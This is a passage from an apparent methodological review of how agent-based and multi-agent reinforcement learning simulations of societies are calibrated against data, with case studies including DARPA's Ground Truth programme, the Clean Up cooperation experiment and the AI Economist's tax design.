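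A common version compares summary statistics. Let $\theta$ be the unknown parameters, $m^{\text{obs}}$ a list of statistics from the real society, and $m^{\text{sim}}(\theta)$ the same statistics averaged over several runs of the model. The calibrated parameters are

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \sum_k w_k \left[m^{\text{sim}}_k(\theta) - m^{\text{obs}}_k\right]^2.$$

The weight $w_k$ sets how much a mismatch on statistic $k$ counts. Modellers often set each weight to one over the squared standard error of the observed statistic, so that precise measurements count for more. The general form replaces the separate weights with a matrix, which allows for correlated errors. The choice of statistics is a judgement about what matters, and if modellers leave out inequality, the best-fitting model may get it badly wrong.

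A single best fit also doesn't show how many other parameter values would have fit nearly as well. *Generalized Machine Learning for Fast Calibration of Agent-Based Epidemic Models* (2025) describes approximate Bayesian computation, which avoids this problem by drawing many sets of parameters, simulating each, and keeping those whose results come close to the data. If the remaining sets differ widely, the data are not enough to determine the parameters. The method requires a very large number of simulations.

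### Two mechanisms and one statistic

Suppose that in an average week, 30% of the households in a village clean the canal. One modeller thinks that some households are specialists who clean every week while the rest never do. Another thinks that all households have the same probability of cleaning and decide afresh each week. The first sets the share of specialists to 0.3 and the second sets the probability to 0.3, so both models match the 30% average exactly.

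Then someone checks which households did the cleaning. Of those that cleaned one week, 90% cleaned again the next. If both statistics have a standard error of 5 percentage points, each gets a weight of $1/0.05^2 = 400$.

| | Cleaning in a given week | Of those, cleaning again a week later | Distance from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 30% | 90% | |
| Specialists | 30% | 100% | $400 \times 0.1^2 = 4$ |
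| Fresh decisions | 30% | 30% | $400 \times 0.6^2 = 144$ |

The model with fresh decisions still fits poorly after recalibration. The best-fitting probability, 0.6, is a compromise that misses both statistics by 30 points and leaves a distance of 72.

The specialists model is much closer but isn't quite right either, so each modeller adds a parameter. In the revised specialists model, about 27% of households always clean, and each of the others has a 4.3% chance of cleaning in any week. The other modeller now assumes that all households are alike but form habits. A household that cleaned last week has a 90% chance of cleaning again, and one that didn't has a 4.3% chance of starting. Both models now match both statistics exactly, but this is weak evidence for either, since a model with two adjustable parameters can often match two numbers.

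The models differ on a third statistic, the share of households cleaning this week that will also be cleaning ten weeks from now. The specialists model predicts 90%, while the habit model predicts 45% because habits lapse. This difference would matter to anyone who wanted to intervene. If the village held one compulsory cleaning day, the habit model predicts that 90% of households would clean the following week, while the specialists model predicts 30%.

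### Matching several patterns at once

In a 2005 paper in *Science*, the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues turned this into a general strategy called *pattern-oriented modelling*. The modeller collects several patterns, preferably at different levels and scales, and discards any model that can't reproduce them all, rather than fitting one striking pattern as closely as possible. Few mechanisms will match all the patterns, even though each may be easy to match alone, provided that the patterns aren't just correlated with one another.

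The patterns also help modelers decide what to include in a model. The 2005 article gives the example of a model of natural beech forests. Its builders wanted to reproduce both the mosaic of young and old patches across the forest and the layering of trees by height, so they had to represent where trees stood and how tall they were. The finished model was then tested against features that had not been used to build it, such as the ages of canopy trees and the locations of very old, giant trees, and it matched them well.

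For agents in Clean Up, a list of patterns might include how much waste is in the river, how many players do most of the cleaning, whether they take turns, and how each responds when a partner stops. The reward term that a researcher chooses can easily produce the first pattern, but is much less likely to produce all four by luck.

### The danger of free parameters

Economists have developed related procedures, three of which Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta (2007) compare in *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*.

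*Indirect calibration* starts from general regularities, such as the Beveridge curve, the tendency for unemployment to be lower when there are more job vacancies. The modeller keeps the agents' rules as close as possible to what is known about behaviour, then runs the model many times for each combination of parameters to check whether that combination could have produced the observed slope. The modeller drops the combinations that fail and studies the rest to learn what causes the curve and to derive further regularities to check. One weakness is that a very general regularity may rule out almost no combinations.

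The *Werker–Brenner approach* uses data earlier. The modeller uses evidence to set a range for each parameter, wider where the evidence is poor, and then weights each version of the model by how well its results agree with observation. Finally, the modeller looks for what the surviving versions have in common, if necessary with help from historians. But if none of the initial versions is close to the truth, the surviving ones won't be either. Windrum and colleagues also warn that calibration draws modellers toward things that are easy to measure, which do not include how people think about their situation.

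*History-friendly* modelling tries to recreate the history of a particular industry. A well-known model of the computer industry's shift from mainframes to personal computers was in practice fitted largely to one company, IBM. Each industry has only one history, and many combinations of parameters could have produced it.

All three approaches are meant to control the same problem. A model with enough free parameters can generate any result, so its agreement with the data is weak evidence for it, and it becomes hard to trace which assumption caused what. Data narrow the range of possible models but often leave several. Windrum and colleagues credit a referee with a practical criterion for policy claims, which is that validation succeeds if every model consistent with the data gives the same answer to the policy question. With only the first two statistics, the two canal models fail this test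 because they give different answers about the compulsory cleaning day.

Another safeguard is to compare the model with one that lacks the mechanism of interest. The Anasazi simulation that Epstein worked on became well known for tracking archaeologists' estimates of the number of households in the valley. Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt it and found that its success depends on two parameters that adjust how many people the land can support. Calibration cut the harvest to 56% of its default level and raised its variability from 0.1 to 0.4. Janssen then tested a simpler model in which the number of households equals the number the valley could feed. Simulating households' decisions about where to live and farm improved the fit only modestly. The fit is therefore some evidence about maize and drought, but little evidence about how the Anasazi made decisions.

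### Ground Truth: societies with an answer key

Researchers can rarely check how good their inferences about real societies are, because the true causes are unknown. DARPA, the US defence research agency, set up the Ground Truth programme to get around this. Four teams built simulated societies, which covered urban life, financial governance, disaster response and geopolitical conflict. Separate teams of social and data scientists, who didn't know the rules of these societies, could collect data from them and run experiments in them. These teams had to explain what caused what, predict what would happen, and prescribe actions that would achieve a given goal. They did this in three rounds, with changes to the simulated societies between rounds.

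*Groups, governance, and greed* (Rager, Leung and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the simulated worlds, whose inhabitants seek wealth and happiness, join groups, compete and vote. Between the first round and the third, the world grew from 100 inhabitants to 10,000, and its causal diagram grew from 34 variables and 80 links to 45 variables and 144 links. Early versions also had dummy variables that affected nothing. The builders removed these when they seemed to be causing the research teams too much difficulty, although real data are full of irrelevant variables.

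The organisers scored the explanations by comparing each team's causal diagram with the true one. *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) gives the results. The table covers the two teams that took part in the whole programme, and its averages are unweighted means of their published scores.

| Measure | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
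| Variables in the team's diagram that were real | 73% | 50–100% |
| Real variables that the team found | 36% | 6–62% |
| Causal links in the team's diagram that were real | 18% | 0–43% |
| Real causal links that the team found | 12% | 0–27% |
| Predictions within the acceptable range | 27% | 4–75% |
| Prescriptions within the acceptable range | 65% | 25–100% |

The teams usually named variables that existed, but more than four in five of the causal links they proposed were false, and they missed almost nine in ten of the true links. A team that overlooked a variable couldn't find the links to it, which accounts for some of the misses.

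The higher score for prescriptions doesn't mean that steering a society is easier than forecasting it, because the questions and the difficulty of landing in the acceptable range differed between tests and between worlds. In the urban world, for example, both teams got every prescription right in the last two rounds but at most 35% of their predictions. The last two rows also leave out the geopolitical world, where a fault in the simulation prevented scoring.

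More data did not reliably improve results. A third team analysed the first round three times, once with each of the other two teams' data and then with everything the simulations had produced. With the full data, it found 74% of the real variables in the disaster world, compared with 41% and 31% using the other teams' data, but it did worse on every measure in the financial world. Across the programme, Naugle and colleagues found no significant relationship between the amount of experimental data teams collected and their performance, but they had few scores and the worlds kept changing.

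They also asked whether teams that understood the causes better made better predictions. On its own, causal understanding accounted for about 1% of the variation in prediction scores and 9% of the variation in prescription scores. It contributed much more to prescription scores in a statistical model that included other factors, but that model was fitted to only 18 scores. The teams attributed the weak link to their prediction methods, which had largely ignored their causal diagrams.

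Graziul, Belikov and colleagues (2022), one of the research teams, reported in *Does big data serve policy?* that variable names misled their analysts, who made assumptions about the simulated processes from the words' everyday meanings. Most methods made little progress on their own, and the team did better when separate groups tried competing approaches.

These results are reason for caution about inferring a mechanism from a good fit. The teams could run experiments that no ethics board would allow on a real society, and they still got most of the causal structure wrong. The comparison is somewhat unfair to social scientists, who would know a great deal about farmers before collecting data in a real village but couldn't trust that knowledge in these worlds. But trained agents are also strange in ways that make ordinary intuitions unreliable.

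### What is different about agents that learn

In a conventional model, a researcher can ask farmers how often they clean and write the answer into the rule. A learned policy is a neural network whose behavior depends on the reward, the simulated world, the learning algorithm and the other agents, so the researcher can adjust it only by changing these and training again. If the agents clean too little, the reward might undervalue reputation, the discount factor might be too low, or training might have stopped too early. Correcting any one of several such problems could bring the cleaning rate into line with the data equally well.

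Rawat contrasts two research cultures. Economists who work with data worry most about identification, meaning whether the data can distinguish the true model from others that would look the same. Reinforcement learning researchers can generate as much data as their computing power allows, which Rawat calls "simulator omnipotence." Anyone who calibrates a trained society to a real one has to deal with both identification and limited computing power.

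Tests of learned agents can also easily measure the wrong thing. Osoba and colleagues found that reinforcement learners could outperform the usual hand-written agents in two models, a game in which players try to pick the less popular side and a model of flu vaccination. This shows that the agents were good at getting reward. A test of the layer of individual behaviour would have compared the agents' choices with people's, including people's mistakes.

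Calibration is also harder when trained populations settle into different equilibria, because the average that enters the calibration formula may describe none of them. A small change in a parameter may also tip some populations from one outcome to another. The distance between simulated and real data then jumps, but the search needs it to change smoothly. Researchers can reduce the problem by fitting the whole distribution of outcomes across seeds, but a single real village provides only one outcome to compare with that distribution.

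Calibration can also take a lot of computing time. Trying 500 sets of parameters with ten seeds each means training 5,000 populations. At about 75 graphics-processor hours each, roughly what Li and colleagues needed for one team in their robustness study, that comes to 375,000 hours. One way to reduce this is to fit a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the simulation's results and suggests which parameters to try next. Another is to adjust the parameters while the simulation is running. *Agent-Based Transport Model Calibration via Online Stochastic Batch Optimization* (2026) does this for the preferences of simulated travellers and needs one run where the usual methods need hundreds or thousands. This would be risky with deep reinforcement learners, because agents whose rewards keep changing may still be acting on habits they learned under the old rewards.

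Training time is the least discussed problem. Windrum and colleagues note that even in ordinary models, deciding whether a step is a day or a year affects calibration. A MARL model has two time scales, the steps within an episode and the course of training. The agents in Clean Up train for about 100,000 episodes, and nothing in the village corresponds to the 40,000th. This matters when a result appears only partway through training, as the benefit of silly rules did. A researcher who compares the village with whichever stage of training fits best has added a free parameter without listing it. Using only fully trained agents avoids this problem, but then the model no longer represents how a society learns, which was one of the main reasons for using MARL.

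Researchers can test a calibration procedure with little extra work by borrowing the idea behind Ground Truth. Before calibrating to a real village, they train a simulated population with a known amount of guilt, treat its behaviour as field data, and check whether the procedure recovers that amount. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust its estimate for the village.

### Learned economies and real data

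Macroeconomics has gone furthest in connecting MARL to data, partly because it already has standard models and statistics. In *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each simulated household decides in every period what fraction of its resources to consume and how much to work. Spending and leisure benefit the household now but leave it with less later. The researcher chooses what households can observe, so the model can reflect that real people never see the state of the whole economy.

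*JaxMARL-BC* (2026) is a fast simulator for economies of this kind and can train up to 200,000 households on a graphics processor. Its first experiment compares trained households with the Krusell–Smith model, a standard model of an economy whose many households face both personal and economy-wide shocks. After training, the policy is frozen and run for 200 new periods, of which only the last 50 count. The experiment uses 200 households and then 100,000. This comparison is a form of docking, however close the agreement, because the benchmark is another model.

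A later experiment compares the simulation with data. It gives households different levels of productivity in using capital, and adjusting the size of these differences can bring the simulation closer to the data. This calibration to overall patterns is useful, but differences in productivity can be adjusted to fit many patterns. To support the claim that they cause the real pattern, one would want separate measurements of how much households' productivity differs, or a forecast for a period whose data weren't used to choose the size of the differences.

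*ADAGE* (2025) calibrates to people more directly. Agents learn inside a simulated world while an outer learning process adjusts the world's parameters. In one application, simulated producers earn rewards for predicting a price accurately, and the data come from a laboratory experiment with human participants. A parameter $\lambda$ limits how well each producer can use information, with $\lambda = 0$ meaning full rationality. The outer process learns how $\lambda$ should be distributed across producers. The calibrated model captured the overall distribution of the experimental data well. The paper also includes the theoretical equilibrium and a version with fully rational agents as baselines, which is good practice, and the comparison suggests that something like limited rationality was at work in the laboratory.

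But the reported errors are distances from resampled versions of the same experimental data. Resampling shows how much the fit might vary by chance, but not whether the same $\lambda$ would predict behaviour in a market with different rules. A model with an adjustable amount of irrationality should fit better than one with none, even if the real participants departed from rationality in some other way.

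These economies have been fitted to data, but neither the productivity experiment nor the price experiment tests them on data held back from the fitting. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026), which uses AI agents as stand-ins for the users of an online service, does run such a test. It fits a correction to users' activity before each experiment and applies it to the period afterwards. For the price market, a researcher could estimate $\lambda$ from half of the laboratory sessions and use that value to predict the other half, preferably sessions run under a different rule for setting prices. The prediction should also be more accurate than that of a simple model, such as one in which producers expect the next price to equal the last one.

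## Do trained agents predict how human groups behave?

Laboratory experiments let researchers give people and trained agents almost the same task and compare their behavior. In *Deep reinforcement learning models the emergent dynamics of human cooperation* (2021), McKee, Hughes and colleagues made the first such comparison in Clean Up, the game of apples and river waste. (Another version of the paper is titled *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*.) They recruited 120 people from a university psychology department's participant pool and trained 120 agents for each of two conditions. Everyone played in groups of five.

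In the *identifiable* condition, each player had a distinct colour, and five bars on the screen showed how much each player had recently cleaned. In the *anonymous* condition, the other four players looked alike and people saw only their own bar. Each human group played seven two-minute episodes under each condition, and half of the groups started with the anonymous one. Each population of agents trained and played under only one condition.

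The two accounts of the study differ on what anonymity meant for the agents. In the 2021 supplement, agents received information about cleaning only from players within nine squares. In 2025, Hughes and colleagues instead described heavy random noise in that information.

### What the reward already contained

The agents' reward is the apples they eat, $r_e$, plus a term for reputation:

$$r = r_e - \alpha \max(\bar c - c_{\text{self}},\, 0) - \beta \max(c_{\text{self}} - \bar c,\, 0).$$

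Here $c_{\text{self}}$ is the agent's own record of recent cleaning and $\bar c$ is the group's average. The $\alpha$ term penalises an agent for doing less than the average and the $\beta$ term for doing more. Each agent draws its own weights uniformly, from 2.4 to 3.0 for $\alpha$ and from 0.16 to 0.20 for $\beta$, so the penalty for falling behind is about 15 times as large as the penalty for being ahead. At every step the program multiplies the record by 0.97 and adds 1 if the agent is cleaning, so a cleaning step counts about half as much after 23 steps.

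Predictably, agents with this reward clean more when they can see what the others have done, and they then eat more apples because a cleaner river grows more of them. McKee and colleagues treat both results as preliminary checks. Their crucial test is where and when players clean, which the reward doesn't specify.

They measured *territoriality*, which is how much players keep to separate parts of the river, and *turn-taking*, which is 0 if the same player makes every trip to the river and 1 if all five rotate strictly. As a further check, they measured how evenly a group spread its cleaning over an episode. The table gives the averages, with the anonymous condition first. The $F$ statistic measures the difference between conditions relative to the unexplained variation between episodes.

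| Measure | Agents | People | $F$, agents | $F$, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning steps per group | 299 → 422 | 337 → 396 | 1090.7 | 199.4 |
| Group's score | 339 → 604 | 982 → 1,227 | 2030.3 | 89.4 |
| Territoriality | 0.58 → 0.42 | 0.42 → 0.36 | 432.0 | 138.4 |
| Turn-taking | 0.56 → 0.75 | 0.58 → 0.62 | 758.3 | 29.4 |
| Evenness over time | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.84 → 0.85 | 81.1 | 9.8 |

All five measures moved in the same direction for agents and people. The $p$-value was 0.0019 for people's evenness over time and below 0.0001 for every other result. People also faced a dilemma. Within a group, each extra step of cleaning went with about one apple fewer for the person who cleaned ($\beta=-0.97$), while groups that cleaned one step more per member ate 3.7 more apples per member.

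### How much of the match was a surprise?

Five matching directions are less impressive than they sound, because the measures are related. In any episode where the group visits at least as many squares of river as it has players, the formula for territoriality reduces to

$$\frac{1}{\text{average number of players who visited each visited square}}.$$

People's scores of 0.42 and 0.36 therefore correspond to roughly 2.4 and 2.8 visitors per square. Players who spend longer in the river cross paths more often, so this score can fall just because people clean more, even if they have no preference about sharing space.

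Turn-taking has a similar problem. Suppose that each trip to the river is made by one of the five players at random, regardless of who went before. The expected score is then

$$1-\left(\tfrac{1}{5}\cdot 1+\tfrac{4}{25}\cdot 0.75+\tfrac{16}{125}\cdot 0.5+\tfrac{64}{625}\cdot 0.25\right)\approx 0.59,$$

where each fraction is the chance that 0, 1, 2 or 3 other turns have passed since that player's last one, and the decimals are the penalties in the scoring rule. The agents' 0.75 is well above this, so they really did rotate. People's 0.62 is barely above it. The random score is lower in groups where some members seldom go to the river, so the rise from 0.58 to 0.62 could mean that people were rotating a little more. It could also mean that more of them were taking part, in no particular order.

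The reward also partly explains why the agents rotate. Less than 5% of an agent's credit for cleaning remains after 100 steps, and the agent starts losing points as soon as the others' credit exceeds its own. No one told the agents to take turns, but because credit fades so quickly, the penalty gives them a reason to keep going back to clean. Rotation wasn't inevitable, though. McKee and colleagues note that agents with other motives had found a variety of solutions to Clean Up, including territorial ones.

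Another explanation, which Hughes and colleagues offer in the 2025 paper, is that turn-taking is easier to learn. A cleaner's return to the orchard is a reliable cue for another player to go and clean, because there will soon be fewer apples. Territories are harder to discover by chance, because five agents wandering at random will hardly ever stay in five separate patches. If this is right, the layout of the game may have led agents and people to similar behaviour, and the match is weaker evidence that they share a motive.

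### Matching directions and matching sizes

Identifiability raised the turn-taking score by 0.19 among agents and 0.04 among people. The published statistics imply that, setting aside differences between groups, identifiability accounts for about 71% of the variation in turn-taking among agents and about 9% among people. Agents cleaned 41% more when identifiable, and people 18% more. The group's score rose 78% for agents and 25% for people. The increases in points were similar, 265 for agents and 245 for people, but people started from a much higher score.

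A small $p$-value means that a difference as large as the one observed would be unlikely if the condition had no effect. With enough episodes, even a tiny effect will produce a small $p$-value. Small $p$-values for both agents and people are therefore evidence that both effects exist, but testing whether the effects are equally large requires estimating the gap between them, with a confidence interval.

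The agents' $p$-values have another weakness: the 336 episodes tested come from only two trained populations, so they amount to a single observation per condition. The human data come from 24 separate groups, which is much better, though a stricter test would reduce each group to a single number, the difference between its two conditions.

The differences in size also shouldn't count against the model, because agents and people played slightly different games. For people, apples grew at full speed until waste covered 30% of the river and stopped growing at 60%, compared with 0% and 32% for agents. Apples and waste also appeared at different rates, and people's episodes had 2,000 steps instead of 1,000. McKee and colleagues made these changes because people and agents have different reaction times. Even a perfect model of people might give different numbers in a different game, so the study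 doesn't settle whether the model can predict sizes correctly. The obvious next step would be to train agents on the human version.

Some researchers now choose human results that allow this kind of comparison. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) selects experiments whose outcome "can be stated as a number rather than as a description". In public goods games, for instance, people contribute close to half of their money in the first round and less in later rounds. A model that reproduces the decline but not the starting level passes only half of that test.

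### Parameters, rival motives and timing

According to the supplement to the 2021 paper, the weights vary between agents to represent individual differences. The supplement doesn't explain why $\alpha$ is centred on 2.7 rather than 1 or 10, and it reports no results for other values. Readers therefore can't tell whether turn-taking appears over a wide range of weights or only near the published ones.

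It is also unclear how strongly the motive drives the agents. Under the published formula, an agent whose record is 1 below the average, or one cleaning step, loses about 2.7 points at every step until the gap narrows. The average agent in the identifiable condition ate one apple, worth 1 point, about every eight steps. Yet Hughes and colleagues write that in trained agents the reputation term is always small compared with the reward from apples, and that it mainly prompts agents to discover cleaning. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, unless the program rescales the records before using them.

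Hughes and colleagues argue that the other known ways to get cooperation in Clean Up wouldn't produce the same pattern, because they don't depend on who is who and so wouldn't be affected by anonymity. They didn't run those models to check. The argument is reasonable for inequity aversion, which depends on how many apples each player gets. It is weaker for agents that match how much others clean, because the anonymous condition removed not only the colours but also the bars showing other people's cleaning, which someone would need to see to match it.

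The "reputation" formula doesn't depend on who is who either. It contains only the group's average, with no term for what people think of each other. One could just as well call it conformity or a sense of fair shares. An experiment could separate these motives by varying the colours and the bars independently. If people clean just as much when they see five bars but can't tell whose they are, they don't need a personal reputation to cooperate.

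The questionnaire provides some evidence that reputation played a role. On a seven-point scale, people's average concern about what others thought of their cleaning was 4.03 in the identifiable condition and 1.82 in the anonymous one. This shows that they noticed they had an audience, but not that they cleaned because of it. Checking whether the most concerned people also increased their cleaning the most would have been an easy and more direct test.

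The 2021 paper presents the model first, calls its results "novel predictions", and then turns to the human data. The 2025 paper presents the human result first and then a model that "captures" it. Neither mentions preregistration, a dated public record of predictions made before the data came in. The team may well have fixed the model beforehand, but without such a record it is safer to say that the agents reproduced the human pattern than that they predicted it.

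### The older tradition of simple learning rules

Economists were testing learning rules against people's choices long before deep MARL. The best-known rule is the one that Alvin Roth and Ido Erev developed in the 1990s. A simulated player has a propensity $q_k$ for each available action $k$ and chooses that action with probability

$$p_k = \frac{q_k}{\sum_j q_j}.$$

After each round, the player adds the payoff to the propensity of the action it chose. If two actions start with propensities of 10 and the player earns 5 from the first, that action's propensity rises to 15 and its probability of being chosen rises from 50% to 60%. In the simplest version, the only free parameter is the size of the initial propensities, which determines how quickly early payoffs change behaviour.

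In 1998 Erev and Roth applied this rule to experiments in which people had played the same game for at least 100 rounds. Each game's only equilibrium required players to randomise. They simulated each experiment using parameters estimated from the others. Even the one-parameter rule described people's play better than the equilibrium did, and allowing for forgetting and experimentation improved the predictions. This is a harder test than the one in Clean Up, because it set the parameters without using the experiment being predicted and compared sizes as well as directions.

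The two approaches also differ in how much experience their simulated players get. A Roth–Erev player gets as many rounds as a person does, so researchers can compare their learning round by round. Each agent in Clean Up trained for 100 million steps, while each person played for 28,000, not counting the tutorials. At the speed people played, an agent's training would take 69 days of continuous play. McKee and colleagues turned learning off before testing the agents, and people's scores didn't change significantly between the first and last episodes of either condition. The study therefore compares trained agents' behaviour with people's, and provides no evidence about whether people learn as the agents do.

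Roth and Erev's simple rule needs a short list of meaningful actions to start from. The agents in Clean Up start without this prior knowledge, whereas people had tutorials and, in many cases, years of experience with video games. But nobody can list every possible way of sharing a river, and deep MARL is most useful for problems like this.

Both approaches can represent differences between people. Given enough rounds, researchers can estimate a Roth–Erev player's parameters separately for each person. McKee and colleagues drew their agents' weights from narrow ranges without reference to any participant, so the agents all put almost equal weight on their records. The human participants varied much more in how concerned they said they were about theirs (standard deviation 1.81 points in the identifiable condition), and some presumably didn't care at all.

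Researchers still use simple rules as stand-ins for people. *Analysing public goods games using reinforcement learning* (Tamura and Morita, 2024) has simulated players play public goods games in groups of different sizes while keeping a running estimate of each action's value. In *Human intergroup coordination in a hierarchical multi-agent sensorimotor task* (Schmid and Braun, 2025), one group of people sensed where a cursor was and another group moved it. Schmid and Braun then simulated several models, including Bayesian learning and bounded rationality, to describe the participants' behavior. The Clean Up study most needs a similar comparison of several models on the same human data.

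### Later tests

The 2025 paper by Hughes and colleagues uses the same 120 participants, so it isn't a replication, and other tests of trained agents against human groups are still rare. The closest recent one, *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026), compares how often people and reinforcement learning algorithms cooperate in a much simpler game, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A cooperation rate means the same thing for both, so the sizes are directly comparable. An earlier version, from 2023, reported that largely the same conditions raised cooperation in both, but that algorithms tended to use different strategies from people. Even in a game with only two actions, then, people and algorithms can respond to conditions in similar ways while using different strategies.

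Other recent work makes claims about people without testing them on people. In *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025) trained eight red and eight blue agents on a coordination game in which colour made no difference to the reward. The agents still came to prefer partners of their own colour, because they had more experience with them. The bias was greatest when the two groups never met, and shrank with practice when they did. Seeing the other group through a wall didn't reduce it, because the agents needed rewarding interactions.

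The agents' lack of prior experience is an advantage in this study, because human participants arrive with a lifetime of experience of groups, and an experiment on them can't easily show what would happen without it. The simulation supports the claim that familiarity alone can produce group bias, but it doesn't establish that this happens in people. Köster and colleagues say that comparing such models with human behaviour would be ideal. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) also lists the absence of human data among its limitations and suggests adding human participants later.

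In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) recruited people to test an allocation rule, not to test whether trained agents behave like them. Reports of mismatches between agents and people are hard to find, and there are too few studies to tell whether this is because agents usually match people or because such results go unpublished.

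### From the game to the canal

Even if the agents' behavior in Clean Up matched people's perfectly, that would be evidence only about the agents. People and agents played nearly the same game, so comparing them can't show whether that game resembles a fishery or an irrigation system. If the game leaves out whatever keeps real canals clean, it does so for both groups, and their behavior could still match.

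The participants had an average age of 21.5, played for less than half an hour and earned half a penny per point. Farmers who share a canal may depend on it for decades. They can talk, change the rules, and refuse to lend a tractor to someone who never helps. Their reputations also last, whereas half the credit for a cleaning step disappears from the agents' reward in 23 steps, or about a second and a half at the speed people played.

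The layout also matters. Everyone in Clean Up has equal access to the orchard, whereas farmers at the top of a canal get water before those at the bottom. Hertz and colleagues describe other laboratory games in which people who could talk but not punish divided the space into equal regions. In other games they describe, some places were more productive, so people rotated. People who took turns in Clean Up might therefore each maintain their own stretch of a real canal, especially if it ran past their fields.

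Researchers could narrow this gap by having farmers play the game and checking whether those who clean the simulated river also turn up to clear silt. A stronger test would be to record how large an increase in cleaning the model predicts, then publish each household's cleaning hours in some villages but not in others. A prediction based on the trained agents would be a 41% increase, although even students in a laboratory increased their cleaning by only 18%.

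## Do policies found in simulation work on people?

A forecast of what would happen if a village published each household's cleaning hours is a policy claim, because it predicts how people will behave under a rule they have never lived with. A good fit to past records is not enough to support such a claim. The two canal models fitted the same records but gave different predictions for the compulsory cleaning day.

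### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas gave the best-known version of this warning in 1976. Economists estimated equations from past data and used them to advise governments on new policies. Lucas objected that the equations summarised decisions people had made under earlier policies. When a policy changes, people have reason to decide differently, and the equations change too. A model can therefore be very good at short-term forecasting but useless for comparing policies.

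The standard example is inflation. In past data, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, and some economists concluded that a government could lower unemployment by keeping inflation permanently higher. But once people expect prices to rise faster, they bargain for higher wages and the benefit disappears. As the economist Herschel Grossman describes the general mechanism, if people base their expectations on the process that really produces events, the features of that process affect their decisions. Those features can include the government's own conduct.

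*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) says that its method of designing taxes "does not suffer from the Lucas critique". Its simulated workers use reinforcement learning to find out how best to earn a living under the taxes a simulated government sets. When the taxes change, the workers learn again, so the method does not assume that they keep their old habits.

Using agents that learn removes the assumption that people don't adapt, but it assumes instead that people adapt as the agents do. Real workers would need to have the same goals as the agents and be about as good at achieving them. Zheng and colleagues assume rational workers, arguing that taxation involves high stakes and repeated decisions. But their agents have trained for hundreds of millions of steps under many different taxes, and they don't take into account whether a tax is fair. If real workers resent a tax,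 or take years to notice how it affects them, they will respond differently, and the Lucas critique applies again.

### Carrying an effect to another population

Even a measured effect may not carry over to a new place. Suppose that a researcher posts the board of cleaning hours in a trial village. Households that walk past it on the way to their fields clean 20 hours more per season, and the rest clean 2 hours more. If $\Delta_g$ is the effect within group $g$ and $s_g$ is that group's share of the target population, the effect in the target is

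$$\Delta_{\text{target}} = \sum_g \Delta_g\, s_g.$$

In the trial village, 90% of households pass the board, so the average effect is $0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 2 = 18.2$ hours. In another village, where only half would pass, the formula gives $0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 2 = 11$ hours. Someone who expected 18.2 hours there would overestimate the effect by 65%.

The formula assumes that the two villages don't differ in anything else that alters the effect. Households that pass the board must respond as the same kind of household did in the trial. If such households add only 12 hours in the second village, perhaps because neighbours there rarely lend each other anything, the true effect is 7 hours. The formula also assumes that every group in the second village appeared in the trial.

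In a social dilemma this assumption is especially doubtful, because households respond to one another. The 20 hours may have depended on nine in ten neighbours also seeing the board. If so, changing the shares would change the effects, and reweighting the old effects would give the wrong answer.

When the trial takes place in a simulation, a researcher can use the formula to adjust for the mix of skilled and unskilled agents. The researcher still has to show that skilled agents respond to the policy as skilled workers do, because the formula doesn't correct for differences between agents and people.

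In his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel calls such inferences extrapolation. Russo (2009) notes in *Comparative process tracing* that social scientists know this as external validity. The central difficulty Steel discusses is the *extrapolator's circle*. To justify extrapolating from a model, a researcher must know that it resembles the target in the relevant ways. But a researcher who knows that much about the target may be able to work out the effect there directly, which would make the model unnecessary.

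*Models and mechanisms*, which is about extrapolating from animals to humans, adds that a method of extrapolation must work even when model and target differ in ways that matter. It proposes *comparative process tracing*, as Steel does. The researcher works out the steps by which the cause produces the effect in the model, then examines the target only at the steps where the two are likely to differ.

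For the canal, the steps might be that households read the board, expect their neighbours to read it, care what the neighbours think, and clean more. Before posting the board, a researcher can find out how many people pass the site and whether known shirkers have trouble borrowing a tractor. If neighbours don't hold shirking against anyone, the board will probably fail, and the researcher can learn this without measuring its effect. If the early steps look promising, the last one remains uncertain, because the researcher can't observe whether households clean more in response to the board until it is up.

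### The AI Economist

Zheng and colleagues' main simulated economy, which Dizaji later extended, has four or ten workers who trade wood and stone for coins and build houses. More skilled workers earn more per house. Each worker gains utility from coins, though less from each extra coin, and loses utility from labour. A simulation covers ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year a planner, which is a neural network like the workers, sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the program shares the revenue equally among the workers.

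The workers learn to maximise their own utility under the current taxes, while the planner learns to set taxes that maximise a measure of social welfare, such as equality multiplied by total income. Training both at once is unstable, because each change in taxes alters what the workers should do, and the planner may be learning from workers who haven't adjusted yet. Workers who face heavy taxes before they know how to earn may also give up working. The team therefore introduces labour costs and taxes gradually. The planner sets very random taxes at first, so the workers experience many tax schedules before the planner starts to optimise.

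In an intermediate version of the paper, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) first tested the method on a problem economists had already solved. In this simpler economy, 100 workers each choose once how many hours to work, and they don't affect one another's choices. The economist Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for the best tax rates in such an economy. It uses the distribution of incomes and their elasticity, which measures how strongly they respond to tax rates. The planner's rates were nearly the same as the formula's, and welfare did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the learning procedure works, but it isn't evidence about people because the test only compares two models.

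In the larger economy, the planner did better than the formula:

| Gain over the Saez tax | 4 workers | 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Equality × total income | 12% | 8.6% |
| Utility, weighted towards low earners | 8% | 2% |

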